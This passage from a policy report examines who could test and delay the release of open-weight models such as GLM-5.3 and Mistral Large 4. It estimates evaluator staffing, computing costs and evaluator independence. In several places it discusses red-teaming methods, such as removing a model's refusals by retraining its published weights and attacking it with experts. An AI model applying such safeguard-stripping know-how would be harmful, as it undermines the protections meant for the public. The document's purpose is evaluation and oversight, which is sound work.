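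GLM-5.3 was a stronger candidate for outside testing. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws than the company expected. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reproduces Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores, which were 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, so Z.ai's figures are probably not wildly inflated. CAISI scored Mythos Preview, a closed model about four months older than GLM-5.3, at 57.2 per cent.

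Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, but Axios names none of them and describes the two weeks of testing as Z.ai's own. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) cautions that the published results are not an independent certification. Chinese security teams working with Z.ai's system found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. But looking for faults in other people's software is different from finding out what an attacker could do with a modified copy of the model.

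Z.ai spent part of the delay strengthening the model's safeguards, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model afterwards. If the new safeguards were mainly refusals, the delay would have helped mainly by giving defenders time to repair their systems.

Mistral gave outsiders the most access. It opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October through a monitored API that automatically blocked malicious requests. A second, private API let leading cybersecurity firms and state authorities test the model's cyber capabilities in more depth, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. These partners used a version with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities (Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*). Their tests therefore came closer to measuring what an attacker could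 do with the weights than a test of refusals would have.

But Mistral chose the testers, and they had at most three weeks. The model was still in training, so they did not examine the version that Mistral published. UA.News' *Mistral releases Large 4 for cybersecurity* reports that Mistral refined the model after the testing and credited the tests with improving its performance. A change that makes a model better at security work can also make it more dangerous, so it should be a reason to test the model again before release.

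A private company, Artificial Analysis, also tested the preview before the weights appeared. Its results, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, show why evaluators need unfiltered access to closed models. Large 4 scored 82 per cent on a test of finding and fixing real vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1. The two closed models had declined some of the tasks. Large 4 therefore beat Astra 50 to 33 on the combined cyber index, although Astra did better on both other tests. An evaluator that treated this ranking as a measure of capability would greatly overstate how much Large 4 added to what the best models can do.

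### Who could have ordered a test or delayed the release

The table is based on the powers that existed when each model was released. "Accredited private" refers to the American state laws that had passed by then, although no state had yet approved an evaluator under them. Each developer could have delayed its own release.

| Model | Question | UK | US | EU | Accredited private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
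| Large 4 | Who could order a test? | Nobody | Nobody | Commission, from 6 October | Nobody |
| Large 4 | Who could run it well? | AISI, with enough chips | CAISI, in part | Appointed experts | A few specialists, each in part |
| Large 4 | Who would pay? | UK government | US government | EU budget | Mistral |
| Large 4 | Who could delay release? | Nobody | Nobody | Commission, on evidence of an infringement | Nobody |
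| GLM-5.3 | Who could order a test? | Nobody | Nobody | Commission, if EU customers had API access | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3 | Who could run it well? | AISI, with enough chips | CAISI, in part | Appointed experts | A few specialists, each in part |
| GLM-5.3 | Who would pay? | UK government | US government | EU budget | Z.ai |
| GLM-5.3 | Who could delay release? | Nobody | Nobody | Commission, but hard to enforce | Nobody |
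| Glimmer | Who could order a test? | Nobody | Nobody | Doubtful | Nobody |
| Glimmer | Who could run it well? | AISI | CAISI | AI Office or appointed experts | Many laboratories |
| Glimmer | Who would pay? | UK government | US government | EU budget | Meta |
| Glimmer | Who could delay release? | Nobody | Nobody | Doubtful | Nobody |

Only the EU column includes anyone who could have ordered a test, and whether they could do so before the weights were published depended on how the developer staged the release. Mistral offered Large 4 through its API three weeks before it published the weights, so the model was already on the EU market. Z.ai offered its model through an API two weeks before publishing the weights. Meta seems to have published Glimmer's weights without an earlier API release, and could have argued that the Commission had no power over the model until then. This mattered little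 for such a weak model, but a developer could release a much stronger one in the same way.

The Commission would also have needed grounds to act. In Mistral's documentation, the classification of the earlier Mistral Large 3 is "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters per token. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, its training would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after

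D = 10²⁵ / (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 34 trillion. Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is an assumption, they would have reached the threshold in about a month. Large 4 may therefore count as a systemic-risk model even if Large 3 did not.

Glimmer's permissive Apache 2.0 licence probably qualifies it for the EU's open-source exemption. GLM-5.3 may not qualify, because its licence requires some large companies that host the model to undergo a security review by Z.ai. In that case Z.ai would have to give the Commission technical documentation, and gaps in it could justify an evaluation even if GLM-5.3 did not pose systemic risk.

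An order to delay release would have been most credible against Mistral, which has its staff and data centres in Europe. Z.ai could have ignored such an order more easily. The Commission could have pressed companies that sell access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in Europe, but this would not have kept the weights off Hugging Face. One of those companies was Mistral, which began offering the model to its customers in August, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

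The entries on who could run the tests differ because the models differ in size. A compressed copy of Glimmer needs less than 20 gigabytes of memory, so a small laboratory could remove its refusals and retrain it. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and needs four to eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips just to run in compressed form. AISI has the relevant experience, but neither it nor CAISI reported modifying GLM-5.2 in these ways, and that model is about three-quarters the size of Large 4.

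### A staffing estimate

We can estimate how many people a mandated evaluator would need by multiplying the number of models by the work each requires. Every input in the table is uncertain, and two are pure assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model families per year | 28 | Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 from 16 months |
| Threats tested per family | 3 | Assumption: cyber, biological and chemical |
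| People per threat | 12 | Stein and colleagues write of "up to a dozen" |
| Weeks per test | 4 | The month given in their appendix |
| Working weeks per person per year | 45 | Assumption |

The work comes to

28 × 3 × 12 × 4 = 4,032 person-weeks a year,

and dividing by 45 gives about 90 full-time staff.

The figure of twelve people per threat is uncertain. Stein and colleagues give it as a maximum and refer readers to their appendix for details, but the appendix does not contain it. The appendix gives an estimate of 10 to 100 people for a month of expert attacks on one model, covering all threats. Three teams of twelve make 36 people, which is within that range. But the appendix also lists other work on the same model: 10 to 100 people for a month to draw out its capabilities with full access, 3 to 20 to judge the evidence, and 2 to 5 to manage the project. With these tasks, the total is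 25 to 225 people for a month.

The next table shows the full-time staff required under each assumption, both for all 28 families and for only the most capable quarter, or seven a year.

| Work per model | All 28 families | Top seven |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams of 12 for four weeks | 90 | 22 |
| Expert attacks, appendix range | 25–249 | 6–62 |
| All four tasks, appendix range | 62–560 | 16–140 |

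The extremes in the last row are unlikely because they assume that every task is cheap or every task is expensive. The appendix figures are still the best available check on the estimate. Based on them, 90 is more likely to be too low than too high if the evaluator does all the work itself.

The count of models may also be too low. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Someone counting families could treat the two as one, and an evaluator that tested each family once would have missed the increase.

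Annual averages also don't show how many people an evaluator needs at once. Testing one model in four weeks takes three teams with 36 people in total, so a body with 22 staff could not do it, even if it had enough staff for the year as a whole. It would have needed 72 to finish GLM-5.3 in the two weeks that Z.ai allowed. Meta and Z.ai announced their models four days apart, and a staff of 90 could test two models at once but not three.

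AISI had just over 100 technical staff at the start of 2026 and would have to put nearly all of them on open-weight models to cover every family. Covering only the seven most capable families would take between a fifth and a third of its staff, which is feasible if AISI drops some other work. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 42 people at an assumed $20,000 a month each, with nothing left for computing. The AI Office has not published a comparable number.

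Finding the top seven would take relatively little staff time. In their appendix, Stein and colleagues estimate that automated benchmarks take one to three people a week and simple manual tests take two to five people a week. Running both on all 28 families would take between two and five full-time staff. But a single benchmark would be a poor way to choose. Large 4 scored 82, 51 and 16 per cent on the three tests in Artificial Analysis's cyber index, so it could look very dangerous or fairly harmless depending on which test the evaluator used.

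### Shortages other than staff

Computing power, access to models, test data, testing tools and lasting funding are also scarce. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator's independence depends on who controls these resources as well as who designs the tests. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes in three joint exercises.

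The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They give the EU AI Office as an example of the reverse, an institute that runs tests others designed. The evidence comes from published documents, so it doesn't prove that either institute was unable to do more, and the exercises took place before the Office's enforcement powers began. The evidence does suggest that the Office may depend on other bodies' tests even though it has the strongest right to demand a model.

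Computing power remains a problem even after a developer publishes the weights, though perhaps for a different reason than one might expect. Retraining Large 4 on 300 million tokens, the amount AISI's researchers used to attack their filtered models, would take

6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. The arithmetic is cheap. The difficulty is having enough connected chips to hold a trillion parameters while changing them, and engineers who can make the system work. More elaborate attacks, such as OpenAI's reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, would probably need much more computation too.

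Adan and colleagues also distinguish between resources an evaluator controls and those a provider can withdraw. They treat a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator while it lasts, but free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. By this standard, an evaluator that OpenAI compensates with free model use is less independent than one with a grant, even if OpenAI never comments on its findings. Unstable funding also makes it hard to repeat old tests when someone finds a better way to modify a published model.

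### Dividing the work between government and accredited firms

One way to reduce the burden is to divide the work, much as Stein and colleagues favour for AI in general. Accredited firms would run standardised tests on every open-weight model, with its refusals removed, and a government body would examine only the most dangerous capabilities. It would also write the secret test questions, repeat some of the firms' tests and decide whether the developer could publish the model.

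Under this arrangement, Muse Glimmer would probably have needed only a week or two with a private firm. GLM-5.3 and Large 4 would have gone on to the government because of their cyber scores. Z.ai's two weeks would have been too short for the second stage, and three weeks would have been tight for Large 4. Mistral would also have had to finish training before the test, or submit the final version for another check.

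If private firms took over the quick tests of all 28 families, the government would save the work of only two to five full-time staff, because most of the work is in the deep tests of the top seven, which the government would keep. The firms would be more useful if the standard tests included retraining, or if the law also covered the many modified versions that users publish. To check the firms' work, the government would need about one person if it repeated a fifth of the quick tests, the share that Gujarat used for its pollution readings.

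The most obvious objection is that, for each model that went to the second stage, a firm and a government body would both have to set up the weights, confirm that their copy worked properly and protect it from theft. Some repetition is valuable, since the agreement between CAISI, AISI and Irregular made their findings on GLM-5.2 more credible. But the evaluators can avoid duplicated setup and security work by sharing a secure computing facility while still running their tests separately.

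However, a shared facility could make the firms dependent on the government. If the government wrote the tests and owned the computers, the firms would control little beyond running the tests. A government that wanted a domestic model to pass could restrict a troublesome firm's computing time without changing its accreditation. Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources were at most partly independent, and these firms would not even design the tests. The law could guarantee each firm computing time for several years and let it add and publish its own tests.

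Blurred responsibility is harder to fix. Suppose a firm tests a biology model as prescribed, the model scores just below the threshold for government testing, and someone later uses a modified copy to cause harm. The firm can say it followed the procedure, the government that it never examined the model, and the developer that it had permission to publish. Boeing and the FAA divided work in a similar way, and the FAA did not fully understand the assessments it relied on. A statute could require one public official to sign every decision to allow publication, including for models that only a firm has tested, and could state that permission does not protect the developer from liability. Dangers could still be missed, but the official would have a strong reason to question borderline results.

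The division could also weaken the government's expertise. A government team that saw only seven models a year might not notice that the standard tests had become too easy, or that small models had started to develop dangerous abilities. The team should therefore fully test a few apparently harmless models, chosen at random. Assuming twelve people per threat and four weeks of testing, one extra model a year would require about three more full-time staff.

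There is also a political objection, because the most sensitive tests would be run by the same kind of body that the White House told to stop publishing its assessments. If officials suppressed a finding about an unreleased model, the private firm might know only that the model had gone to the second stage. If an independent regulator also received the firm's results, ministers could not easily remove the record. The regulator would also need the right to see the government's results, because its deeper tests could find dangers that the firm's tests had missed.

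None of this would have forced Z.ai to submit GLM-5.3. But once the weights were public, a firm could have published results within days, and the government could have published more thorough ones about a month later, in time to help Mistral and other hosts decide whether to keep offering the model.
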